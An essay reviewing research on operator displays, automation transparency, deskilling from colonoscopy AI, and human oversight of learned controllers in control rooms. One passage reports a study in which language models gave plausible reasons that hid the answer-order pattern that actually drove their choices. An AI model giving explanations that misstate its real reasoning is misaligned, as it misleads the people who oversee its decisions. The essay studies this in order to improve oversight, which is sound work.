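Sixteen aerospace students attended a half-hour lecture on five types of conflict and the recommended solution to each. They then practised on a radar screen, eight with the diagram and eight without. On the second day, after a short recap, all sixteen practised for almost another hour without the diagram.

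The test consisted of five 90-second scenes, each with three aircraft. In two of them, the third aircraft made the recommended solution a bad one, so the students had to depart from what they had learned. The researchers excluded one student with very unusual results from each group, leaving seven in each.

No student let the aircraft get too close. The groups did not differ significantly in how well or how quickly they recognised the conflict, chose an aircraft or chose a direction. In the harder of the two scenes that called for a new solution, three of the seven students trained on radar alone chose the wrong direction, compared with one of the seven trained with the diagram. The difference favours the diagram, as one would hope if the display teaches, but it amounts to only two students.

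Students who had trained with the diagram did give aircraft significantly shorter detours in four of the five scenes. With five tests, though, a cautious threshold would be *p* < 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05, and only one of the differences meets it. In the fifth scene, several students from the diagram group turned an aircraft back towards its route too early and had to correct it.

The two groups also reasoned differently. Each group completed 35 test runs, and the researchers classified how the student began each one. Students who had trained with the diagram began with knowledge-based reasoning in 11 runs, compared with four in the other group. One student in the diagram group considered whether an aircraft would stay clear of both of the others and could return to its route later. A more typical student might name the type of conflict and apply the rule.

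Borst and colleagues concluded that an ecological interface can change how people think about a problem even after the interface is removed. That seems fair, but more reasoning is not necessarily a sign of greater knowledge. Experienced controllers reason less than novices because they recognise familiar situations. Students who had just lost their diagram might have reasoned more because they were unsure what to do, and Borst and colleagues allowed that confusion could have contributed. The students' shorter detours are some evidence against this explanation, since they suggest that the extra thought went into finding better routes.

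The classification is also uncertain. The two people who transcribed the recordings did not know which group each student was in, but nobody checked whether a separate analyst would have classified the runs the same way. And some students may simply have been better at describing their thoughts.

The diagram may have affected learning even though the test scores were similar. With seven people in each group, a difference would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is very large for research on learning, and about four times the size of the generation effect.

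In *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) compared novice pilots who learned to control an aircraft's speed and flight path with an ecological display to a control group. The pilots with the display flew better at first and more consistently than the control group, and didn't report a higher workload. The difference faded with practice, and by the end the two groups' performance was not significantly different. The display may therefore have helped people learn the skill sooner, but we can't tell from how well they flew whether they could explain what it showed.

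### Doctors who had become used to AI

The Delft students were beginners. Experienced people may have more skill to lose when a display does part of their work. A study of colonoscopy examined how doctors performed without such a display.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can raise this rate by marking possible growths on the live image. The mark is a highly compatible cue because it appears where the doctor has to look.

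*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers could therefore compare doctors' work without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

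| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than before (plausible range about two to ten). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods.

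The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the lead researchers, who thought over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025). The paper suggests that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated and focused when making decisions without it. It cites an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

However, this was an observational study, and it had no comparison group of similar centres working without AI over the same months. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The analysis covers 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas.

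The detection rate with AI on gives some support to these explanations. An analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so the rate with AI at the Polish centres should have been about 36% if nothing else had changed. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. A change in the patients or the workload would lower the rate both with and without AI, and so would a habit of moving the camera less thoroughly, because the software can only mark what the camera sees. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

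The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

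Zhou (2025) reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: Could It Be Making Us Worse?* The evidence does little more than raise that question. The Decoder noted that the study involved only one AI system and very experienced doctors, and reported that experts wanted more rigorous research and safeguards such as regular practice without AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves called for randomised trials in which the same doctors work under both conditions.

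If the effect is real, many trials may also overstate how much AI helps. In these trials, researchers compare detection with and without AI among doctors who use both, and using AI would make those doctors worse when they work without it.

Even if the effect is real, it is only partly relevant to Bainbridge's doubt. She asked whether operators learn how a process works, but these doctors had learned to recognise adenomas decades earlier and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what one looks like. It seems more likely that they had got used to waiting for the software's mark and searched less actively when it was missing. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, which a future study could test by leaving the software off for longer.

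### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies compares two displays that show the same information but differ in how easy they are to take in, which is the comparison Bainbridge had in mind. The P+F display shows more information than the P display, the Delft diagram adds information to the radar, and the colonoscopy software adds an automated assessment.

A better experiment would train three groups on the same simulated plant for months. The first group would have the balance graphics. The second would see the same flows and balances as numbers and would have to do the arithmetic. The third would have an ordinary mimic display. Automation would control the plant most of the time, as it does in real control rooms. The researchers would balance the groups for cognitive style, and could ask half the people in each group to regularly explain their actions.

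At the end, everyone would take three tests:

- **No display at all.** They would predict how the plant will respond to given flows, and suggest causes if it did something else.
- **A new display.** They would diagnose faults that their training had not covered, on a screen that was equally unfamiliar to all three groups. This avoids the problem with the interface swap, where one group had already spent months with the screen that the other was seeing for the first time.
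- **Their own display.** They would diagnose similar faults with the screen they were used to.

If Bainbridge's suspicion is right, people with the graphics should do best on their own display but worse than the numbers group on the other two tests. If they do at least as well as the numbers group on all three, the graphics save effort without reducing understanding. The mimic group would show how much people learn from having the balances on the screen in any form.

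It would be worth testing operators again some months later, because in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment the better study method looked worse on a test given after five minutes. The test might also include a relation that nobody had taught, to show whether operators had learned it from the display. *Supporting Discovery Learning in Air Traffic Control through Ecological Interfaces*, a later study from Delft with 28 participants, took this approach by examining how novices could pick up an unstated rule of thumb.

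The main obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, each group needs about 64 people, or 192 for three groups. If each person spent 25 hours on the simulation, as Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's students did, the experiment would take 4,800 hours, 12 times as long as theirs. Even 25 hours is very little compared with the years operators spend in a control room.

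A cheaper version could use the refresher training that many operators already do in simulators. An instructor could blank out the balance graphics during one exercise and ask the operators what each tank is doing and why. Plants choose their own displays, so comparing plants would be less reliable than a randomised experiment. But the test would involve experienced operators, whose knowledge Bainbridge was worried about.

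## Does it help to show what the automation is doing and why?

An operator who can explain what every tank is doing may still not know what the controller will do next. Suppose 8 kg/s flows into a reservoir and 5 kg/s flows out. The balance graphic correctly shows that the level should rise. The controller may be refilling the reservoir after a period of high demand, in which case the inflow will drop on its own, or the inlet valve may have stuck open, in which case the reservoir will overflow. The operator can't tell which from the mass balance, because it doesn't show what the automation is doing.

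Ecological interface design can easily leave out what the automation is doing and why, because its graphics are based on the plant's physics and purpose. In the DURESS experiments, the students set the valves and heaters themselves, so there was little automation to show.

Automation transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Designers of remote-controlled robots use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite, a system so smooth that the operator forgets it is there. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls the first meaning "seeing-into" and the second "seeing-through".

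MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, has been described as a case of seeing-through that went wrong. Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure light for another system. The regulator approved leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should always show what automation is doing, but hiding it is reasonable only if nobody will have to correct it. Electronic stability control in cars, which they credit with saving thousands of lives a year, corrects a skid without giving the driver an explanation, and the driver almost never has to take over partway through. Boeing, by contrast, was relying on pilots to step in if MCAS went wrong.

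### Action, reason and projected result

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises its three levels, each of which includes the levels before it.

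The tank with the growing leak shows what they might look like in practice, 20 minutes after the leak began.

| Level | What it covers | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal and the current or proposed action | Holding the level on target, with the inlet valve 60% open and still opening |
| 2 | The reason | The tank needs 12 kg/s to hold its level, 2 kg/s more than it delivers |
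| 3 | The projected result and its uncertainty | Valve fully open in 67 to 100 minutes, after which the level will fall |

The range at level 3 allows for the leak growing a fifth faster or slower than it has so far. The level 3 line would be the most useful of the three because it gives the operator more than an hour's notice while the level chart is still flat. A cockpit mode label is closer to level 1, so pilots have to supply much of the rest from memory, which is one reason they lose mode awareness.

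The levels are less clear in practice than in the table. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels, sometimes within a single design, so "level 2" in one experiment may not be "level 2" in another. They judged the evidence for the model unconvincing. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the level rose, but the effects on situation awareness were few and weak. They also thought the tests needed a comparison group with no transparency information.

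### Three experiments with licensed nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear plant simulators. The first two concerned automation that acts on individual components. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) defines the main kinds, which include controllers, interlocks that prevent unsafe actions, limitations and protections that keep readings within operating and safety values, and programs that switch a group of components on or off in a set order.

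A plant has many of these devices, and their effects can look like faults. A pump that will not start may be broken, or an interlock may be holding it off because a downstream valve is shut. An operator who cannot see the interlock may send someone to inspect a working pump.

In these two experiments, the transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, and separate displays let operators examine controllers and programs more closely. In the second experiment, operators also received verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

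The third experiment used a different kind of automation, which carried out the plant's procedures itself. Extra displays showed which part of a sequence it was executing, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without these displays, operators had to work out the state of the plant from the process readings.

The fullest comparison of the results is in a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. It gives the direction of each effect rather than its size:

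| Effect of more transparency | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
| Verifying information about the plant | Better | Worse |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Achieving the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

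In the second experiment, operators' awareness improved when messages gave both the failed equipment and the reason it had failed, but not when messages only described what had happened. Operators rated their own awareness, so this result may partly reflect confidence, but the improvement in detection doesn't depend on self-ratings.

In the third experiment, the transparent displays seem to have drawn operators' attention away from the plant. Operators made fewer verifications and also detected fewer deviations, which suggests that the new displays had not made those verifications unnecessary. Van de Merwe and colleagues propose that the operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the process and the automation, and that the separate displays grabbed their attention.

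The separate displays are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the component experiments also had some separate displays. The automation had also changed. In what appears to be the same experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning date to 2009, the automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Operators with months of practice might learn when to look at the automation and when to look at the plant.

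A study could separate these explanations by keeping the procedure automation but moving its information onto the ordinary plant displays. If detection recovered, the separate screens caused the problem; otherwise, operators may have too much to follow when one system runs the whole plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that the benefits found for component automation will carry over to procedure automation.

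### What happens to workload and response time

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched the literature from 2000 to the start of 2021 and found 17 experimental papers that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Only two reported a higher workload with more transparency. In one, people looked at the display for longer, which may just mean that they were reading the added information. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, an odd result that the researchers attributed to the extra text.

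The results for response time were mixed. In the experiments where people judged proposals from the automation, responses were faster in two, slower in one and no different in one. This is not surprising, because reading a reason takes time but can save people from having to work it out themselves. Speed is also a doubtful measure here, because it is better to take longer and reject bad advice than to accept it quickly.

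When people were shown what the automation was doing and why, they generally became better at accepting its correct proposals and rejecting its incorrect ones, and no experiment in the review found that their decisions became less accurate. In an air traffic control task, they also had fewer conflicts between aircraft. The benefits were least clear when people only monitored the automation, which is the job Bainbridge worried about most. The six papers on monitoring provide little evidence about performance because the participants had no other task.

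Twelve of the 17 papers used participants who were not experts in the work, and more than half concerned military tasks. The review is therefore stronger evidence that transparency helps people choose between a computer's plans than that it helps an operator during a quiet night shift.

If extra information distracts operators from the plant, one answer is to show only what the task requires. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical method for this and applies it to a model power grid with 118 nodes. The method searches for the fewest readings that let the user follow the task, and requires more of them when the user trusts the automation less.

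One example is a robot that carries a camera and has to stay above a minimum speed. A user who watches the robot's position can also work out its speed and acceleration from how the position changes, so one reading provides three quantities. A speed reading provides only speed and acceleration, because the user can't recover the position from it, but those two are enough for the task if the user trusts the automation. A user with the least trust needs all three quantities plus the camera's heading, which takes two readings, one of position and one of heading.

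This method keeps the display sparse, but that is risky under abnormal conditions. If the display already shows position, the method treats a speed reading as unnecessary, although a mismatch between the two could reveal a faulty sensor. The method also assumes that the automation works as designed. An operator whose automation has run well for years would get the sparsest display, and would have little to check the automation against when it went wrong. The method alone does not show how well real operators would perform with the resulting display.

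Letting operators choose how much the automation shows them does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied decision aids for controlling uninhabited vehicles. People used the advice more accurately when the aid was more transparent, but those who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than those given a fixed level.

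### When nobody wrote the rules

An engineer can explain an interlock by showing the rule someone wrote for it, but a learned controller has no such rule. If the controller is a neural network, training has adjusted thousands or even billions of numbers until its outputs fitted the examples. None of those numbers has to represent anything an operator would recognise, such as a leak, so showing them all on the screen would not make the controller easier to understand.

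Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three levels at which operators might understand future automation. Operators may fully understand how it works, or they may hardly notice it, as with stability control. Between these is "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified account that lets them judge the decisions of a system they cannot fully understand. For many learned systems, such an account may be the most that a display can offer.

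A display can show which inputs a learned controller is using, even if it doesn't explain the controller's reasoning. At Texas City, a learned controller that relied on the tower's faulty level transmitter would have gone wrong for the same reason the operator did. If the display marks the transmitter as the controller's main input, an operator who doubts the reading knows to doubt the controller too.

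The display can also show the range of conditions the controller was trained on. If training covered demands of 3 to 8 kg/s and demand is now 12, a marker outside a shaded band would warn the operator that the controller was not trained on demand this high. But a combination of readings can be new even when each reading is inside its own band. Training may have included high inflows and falling levels but never both together, which is the pattern a large leak produces.

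Many learned models also produce a confidence figure. The figure is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence turn out to be right. But this average can hide poor accuracy in the abnormal conditions an operator has to deal with. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions with 90% confidence, of which 980 are routine and 20 concern abnormal conditions. If it is right in 890 of the routine cases and 10 of the abnormal ones, it is right in 90% of all cases, as the confidence figure indicates, but in only half of the abnormal ones.

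When a display shows a low confidence figure for the automation's advice, people reject more of the wrong advice, but they also reject more of the correct advice and take longer to decide. They become more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad.

The most promising check uses a calculation the model did not learn, such as a mass balance. Suppose a reservoir holds 600 kg with 5 kg/s flowing out, and a learned adviser recommends an inflow of 3 kg/s and predicts that the reservoir will still hold 600 kg two minutes later. The mass balance gives only 360 kg, because the reservoir loses 2 kg every second. A display could draw both predictions on the same chart, and the operator would see them diverge without knowing anything about the model.

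The structural displays from earlier sections could help operators check learned automation, because mass is conserved whatever is controlling the valves. However, the check depends on the same meters, and it catches only advice that contradicts physics. An adviser could recommend filling the reservoir until it overflows, and accurately predict when it will overflow, without violating the mass balance.

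### Explanations generated afterwards

Another approach is to build a second program that explains the first one's decisions after they are made. Skraaning and colleagues list several techniques, including replacing the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly, estimating how much each input affected the output, and drawing pictures of the model's workings. Researchers originally developed these methods for the people who build AI systems. Those people have time to test an explanation, but an operator may have only a minute.

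A simpler model used to explain the automation can match the original in 98 cases out of 100. If those 98 are routine and the other two are faults, the explanation will be wrong during an emergency, when the operator needs it most.

A language model can put such results into ordinary sentences or justify its own advice. These explanations are easy to read, but they may not describe how the system reached its decision. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models a set of example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then often picked the first option for new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Someone reading those reasons could not have learned from them why an answer was wrong.

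An explanation can also be true but leave out what the operator needs to know. Suppose the reservoir's inflow meter reads 8 kg/s when the true flow is 7 kg/s. The water gets too hot, and an adviser recommends cutting the heater from 1,008 kW to 882 kW "because the temperature is above its target and less heat will bring it down". The operator checks the thermometer, sees that the temperature is too high, and accepts the advice. The cut brings the temperature down, but because the explanation was correct, the operator has a reason to stop looking for the cause, and the faulty meter stays in service.

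People are inclined to accept explanations like this one. They tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to understand, even though good writing can make a false statement easy to understand too. A detailed reason also gives the impression that somebody has already checked it. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

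The operator could instead ask for an explanation that can be tested. "The inflow meter may be faulty, and if so the tank upstream will be draining more slowly than the meter indicates" is a better explanation than a confident paragraph about temperature, because the operator can check the upstream tank and find out whether the explanation is wrong.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

An experiment can report that transparency improved decisions even if people caught fewer of the automation's errors. Suppose an adviser gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and explanations make people more willing to agree:

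| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 80 |

The average improves because most of the advice is good, but the operators now miss 16 errors instead of 8. That might be acceptable for shopping recommendations, but it could be a bad result in a control room, where one accepted error may do more harm than a dozen needless rejections.

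*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps people accept and reject advice more accurately, but that a bias towards agreeing has sometimes made them less accurate. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked an automated planner's proposed diversions less when the planner was more transparent.

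Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people a deliberately imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships in a simplified simulation. In their first experiment, they used only a few sentences of instruction to tell some people beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. These people followed its recommendations more and performed better. But greater compliance is what the table above describes, so the gain in overall performance doesn't establish that people got better at spotting the aid's mistakes. A machine-learned aid would also be harder to describe this way, because a list of its inputs doesn't explain how it combines them.

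Professional navigators are closer to real operators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 of them to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their workload. Supervising a system requires interpreting what it shows, but a navigator who does this well can still trust a system that has failed to detect a rock.

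Some recent work measures only how well people think they understand the situation. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both. They rated their overall awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and did not report a higher workload.

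This held even when the screens were switched off, which is strange if the ratings measure what people knew. The overall score also falls when people find a situation demanding, so a vest that gave them less to look at could have raised the score without giving them more information. The car and drone did not malfunction, and the vest showed where the hazards were, not what the vehicles would do about them. So the experiment is better evidence about getting people's attention than about helping them supervise an AI system that makes mistakes.

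A test of computerised nuclear procedures addressed this question more directly, although the software was not a learned model. For each step, the system checked whether a reading met the required condition and showed a green tick if it did. The researchers deliberately made it give some ticks wrongly and withhold others wrongly. Unlicensed operators at a training centre noticed when a tick was wrongly withheld, which stops the procedure and makes people look for the reason. They did not notice when the system wrongly gave a tick, which lets them carry on.

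In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew did not make this mistake because they checked everything, as their plant's rules for conducting operations required and as they had trained to do. This habit protected them, rather than the display, but confirming each step that a computer has already confirmed gives the shift supervisor more work.

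## How can one control room serve both fast reaction and understanding?

A crew that checks the computer's work has to find the evidence first. In a modern control room, that evidence may be on any of several hundred screens, and the operator can see only a few at once.

Bainbridge recommended at least one permanent source for each kind of information that operators cannot easily work out from another. An operator cannot use a flow diagram to find where a pump stands in the building, for example. She also thought operators should not have to page between screens to learn that something is wrong elsewhere in the plant, or to collect the readings for a single decision.

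Bainbridge's advice allows a control room to have one display for fast reaction and another for reasoning, provided that both stay in view and fit together. She wanted researchers to concentrate on how the displays fit together instead of looking for the best display for each job on its own.

### An overview beside the task screens

Paging through displays does harm beyond the few seconds it takes. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) studied the work operators do to manage their screens, such as opening displays and arranging windows, in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*. They found evidence that this work takes attention away from the plant. They also found that busy operators stop doing it and so miss whatever is on the displays they have not opened.

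In one study, six two-person crews of nuclear operators each completed 16 simulator trials with different alarm displays. Some operators stopped scrolling through the alarm list when they became busy. Under heavy workload, they generally gave up on the list and used the alarm tiles, which have fixed positions. In another study, five crews chose a set of trend charts at the start of a session and rarely changed it after a disturbance began. Anaesthetists using a new patient monitor similarly arranged the important variables in windows to see them together.

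A designer cannot count on operators to open the right screen in an emergency. *Demonstration and Evaluation of an Advanced Integrated Operations Concept* (Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues, 2020) describes a workstation that Idaho National Laboratory designed with this in mind. One screen shows the whole plant, another shows the readings that matter for the current task, and two more are for carrying out tasks. Operators from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona reviewed the design in a workshop. Their comments can help improve the design but do not show that operators would catch a fault sooner with it.

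Experiments on overview displays have been less encouraging. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, asked 25 licensed operators quick questions about a simulated plant, such as the total flow of auxiliary feedwater. The operators used their workstation screens, a large overview or both. Which displays they used made no significant difference to their accuracy or speed in either of two studies.

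However, the researchers had opened all the necessary screens beforehand and told the operators not to change them. An overview should mainly help by reducing the need to switch between screens, so the experiment could not measure its main benefit. The results do suggest that an overview adds little when the operator can already see the same readings.

In one of the two studies, the overview matched the workstation screens, and operators answered 90% of the questions correctly, taking about 9 seconds each. In the other, the overview used different colour codes from the workstation screens, and operators answered 86% correctly, taking 15 seconds each. Fernandes and colleagues think the mismatch probably hurt performance, which would be consistent with Bainbridge's advice. But some operators in the second study came from a different type of reactor and took about twice as long as their colleagues,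 which could explain much of the difference in speed.

### Structural graphics beside the mimic diagram

An overview that is always in view can still be hard to read. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) compared two overviews that showed the same variables from the same refinery process. The schematic overview was a mimic display with numbers, so operators had to remember the limits. The functional overview used shapes that marked the normal range and the alarm limits, and it grouped the readings by what the equipment does.

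Eighteen refinery operators watched recorded upsets on both displays while matching pictures of flags, a task that stood in for the other work operators do while monitoring.

| | Schematic overview | Functional overview |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the operators reported | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Correct answers about the state of the process | 56.4% | 62.8% |

The functional overview did not slow the operators' flag matching. Even with the overview, they failed to report about seven in ten changes. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it included readings returning to normal, and operators got credit only for changes they mentioned aloud.

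This is better evidence for marking limits than for drawing mass balances. The shapes and the layout both changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, although the operators gave more credit to the shapes in their comments. A consortium led by Honeywell, which sells control systems, sponsored the study.

The gain was mainly in noticing changes, as at Halden, where structural displays helped operators before the first alarm. Neither result is a reason to remove the mimic diagram, because an operator who sees that 1 kg/s of water is missing still needs to know which valves and pipes a colleague should inspect. For a plant whose operators have used mimic displays for years, the safest arrangement is probably to keep the diagram and add balance graphics next to it, as the P+F display did.

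### Trends of what the controller is doing

A chart of the controller's output next to the value it controls can reveal a fault that the controller is masking, as the valve chart did for the leaking tank. The evidence that operators benefit from such charts is mostly indirect. The functional overview in the refinery study included a symbol for controller output, but it was one of eight new symbols, so its effect can't be separated from that of the others. *Overview of Displays for nuclear control rooms* reports positive feedback on trends and balance graphs, but this doesn't show that they help people find faults sooner.

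The crews that O'Hara and colleagues describe also liked trend charts but said they had no time to set one up in an emergency, so the designer has to choose the readings and the time scale in advance.

A chart can cover too little time to show a slow fault. Suppose a small leak makes the inlet valve open by 0.05 percentage points a minute. A ten-minute chart shows a rise of half a point, which looks like a flat line. An eight-hour chart shows a rise of 24 points, but it squeezes a sudden five-minute disturbance into about 1% of its width. One chart of each length would cover both cases but take more screen space.

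### Screens that change with the situation

Because space is limited, designers have long considered changing the display to suit the situation. Bennett (1997) used the term "dynamically adaptive interface" for an interface that changes its displays or controls in response to measurements of the user. William Rouse had suggested in 1981 that a computer could identify which of Rasmussen's modes an operator was using and choose a display to match. Bainbridge remarked that he did not say how, and that nobody knew how much these changes would confuse operators who had not made them themselves.

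Generative AI makes such changes easier, because a program can now compose a screen, not just choose one from a set. *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg (Öberg, 2026), proposes six principles for doing this in process industries. The layout should stay fixed, and strong colours should mark only what needs attention. The program should add context to alarms and combine information from different sources and shifts. It should adapt less when time is short or the situation is unfamiliar, and it should explain its changes and let the operator override them.

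These limits are sensible and came partly from interviews at industrial sites. A leader of operators at a pulp and paper plant compared a display that changes with context to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. An operator in the same industry said that an AI monitoring system was mostly reliable but could freeze when values diverged widely, which is when its help would be most useful.

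But the thesis does not show that an adaptive interface following these principles would work. Its abstract mentions interviews with eight operators, but its list of participants includes only one operator and one operator leader. Most of the others were designers, managers and specialists. Öberg illustrated the principles with static pictures. Six designers then had ten minutes to read three of the principles and sketch a screen, and nobody used a working version to find a fault.

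One interviewee from the oil and gas industry suggested emphasising fast-changing readings and playing down stable ones. This would reduce clutter but could hide the leak in the tank.

Suppose a program highlights any reading that moves by more than one percentage point a minute, with the target level counting as 100%, and fades the rest. The inlet valve opens by only half a point a minute, so its reading stays faded for the 100 minutes it takes to reach its limit. The level holds steady during that time, so the valve reading is the only moving sign of the leak. The level then starts to fall, and the program highlights it after about 17 more minutes, less than two minutes before the low-level alarm sounds. The operator would have gone almost two hours without any sign of the leak being highlighted.

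Reducing adaptation in unfamiliar situations might not help, because the program would first have to detect that they are unfamiliar. The plant appears to be running normally when the level is steady and the valve is within its usual range.

A safer rule is to let the program add to a fixed screen but never remove anything from it. The program could also respond when readings do not fit together, instead of responding to the current mode. In the tank, it could show the balance graphic when inflow exceeds outflow but the level stays constant, though a faulty meter could make this check wrong.

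Hiding parts of an interface may also affect what people learn. In experiments published in 2010, Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere studied desktop software that reduced its menus to the functions people were likely to need. This could make routine tasks faster, but people were less aware of the functions they had not used. An operator who sees only the readings for normal running may similarly know little about what else is available when something unusual happens. The comparison is loose, since a missing menu item is a small inconvenience and the participants were not supervising a process, but the experiments come closer to testing the risk than anything in the thesis.

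Before installing a generated interface, engineers could replay recordings of past faults and check whether the first disturbed reading stays on the screen. They should replay each recording several times, because a generative program may not produce the same screen twice. Failing this test would be a good reason not to use the interface, though one that passes might still not cope with an unanticipated event.

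### What standards and laws require

Current standards deal more with helping operators notice a problem than with helping them understand it, and most are guidance rather than law. NUREG-0700, the guidelines that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review control room designs, draws partly on O'Hara and Brown's research. Nuclear Engineering International mentions it among the guidelines that stress showing how readings change over time. A separate US rule, written after Three Mile Island, calls for a console that displays the plant's main safety readings and indicates when they approach their limits.

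ISA-101 is a voluntary standard for displays in process industries. As Öberg explains, it arranges them in four levels: an overview, displays for each unit, detailed displays for tasks, and diagnostic displays. This resembles Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, but ISA-101 moves from the whole plant to its parts, while Rasmussen's hierarchy moves from the plant's purpose to its physical form. A company could therefore provide all four levels as mimic diagrams without showing a mass balance.

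Under IEC 62682, a standard for alarms in the process industries, alarms are reserved for conditions that need a timely response from the operator, and the company should work out that response beforehand. This helps to prevent alarm floods, but it favours events that somebody has foreseen. An alarm on the mass balance partly avoids this problem, because the planned response can be to find out where the water is going, whatever the cause.

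Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

| | For detection | For understanding |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0700 | Displays that keep operators aware of the plant's state | Displays that fit the way operators think about the plant |
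| ISA-101 | An overview of the whole process | Diagnostic displays, and training in how to use the interface |
| IEC 62682 | Alarms for conditions that need a timely response | A documented cause, consequence and response for each alarm |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Means of noticing anomalies in the AI system | Means of understanding the AI system and interpreting its output |

Article 14 requires an understanding of the AI system, not of the plant. An operator might know exactly when a learned controller tends to fail and still be unable to explain why a tank is emptying. None of these documents requires a designer to show that operators still understand the process after years of using a display.

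Licensing rules for operators fill part of this gap. Licensed reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year and regular written examinations, which can include questions on thermodynamics and fluid flow. Many other process industries have no equivalent licence.

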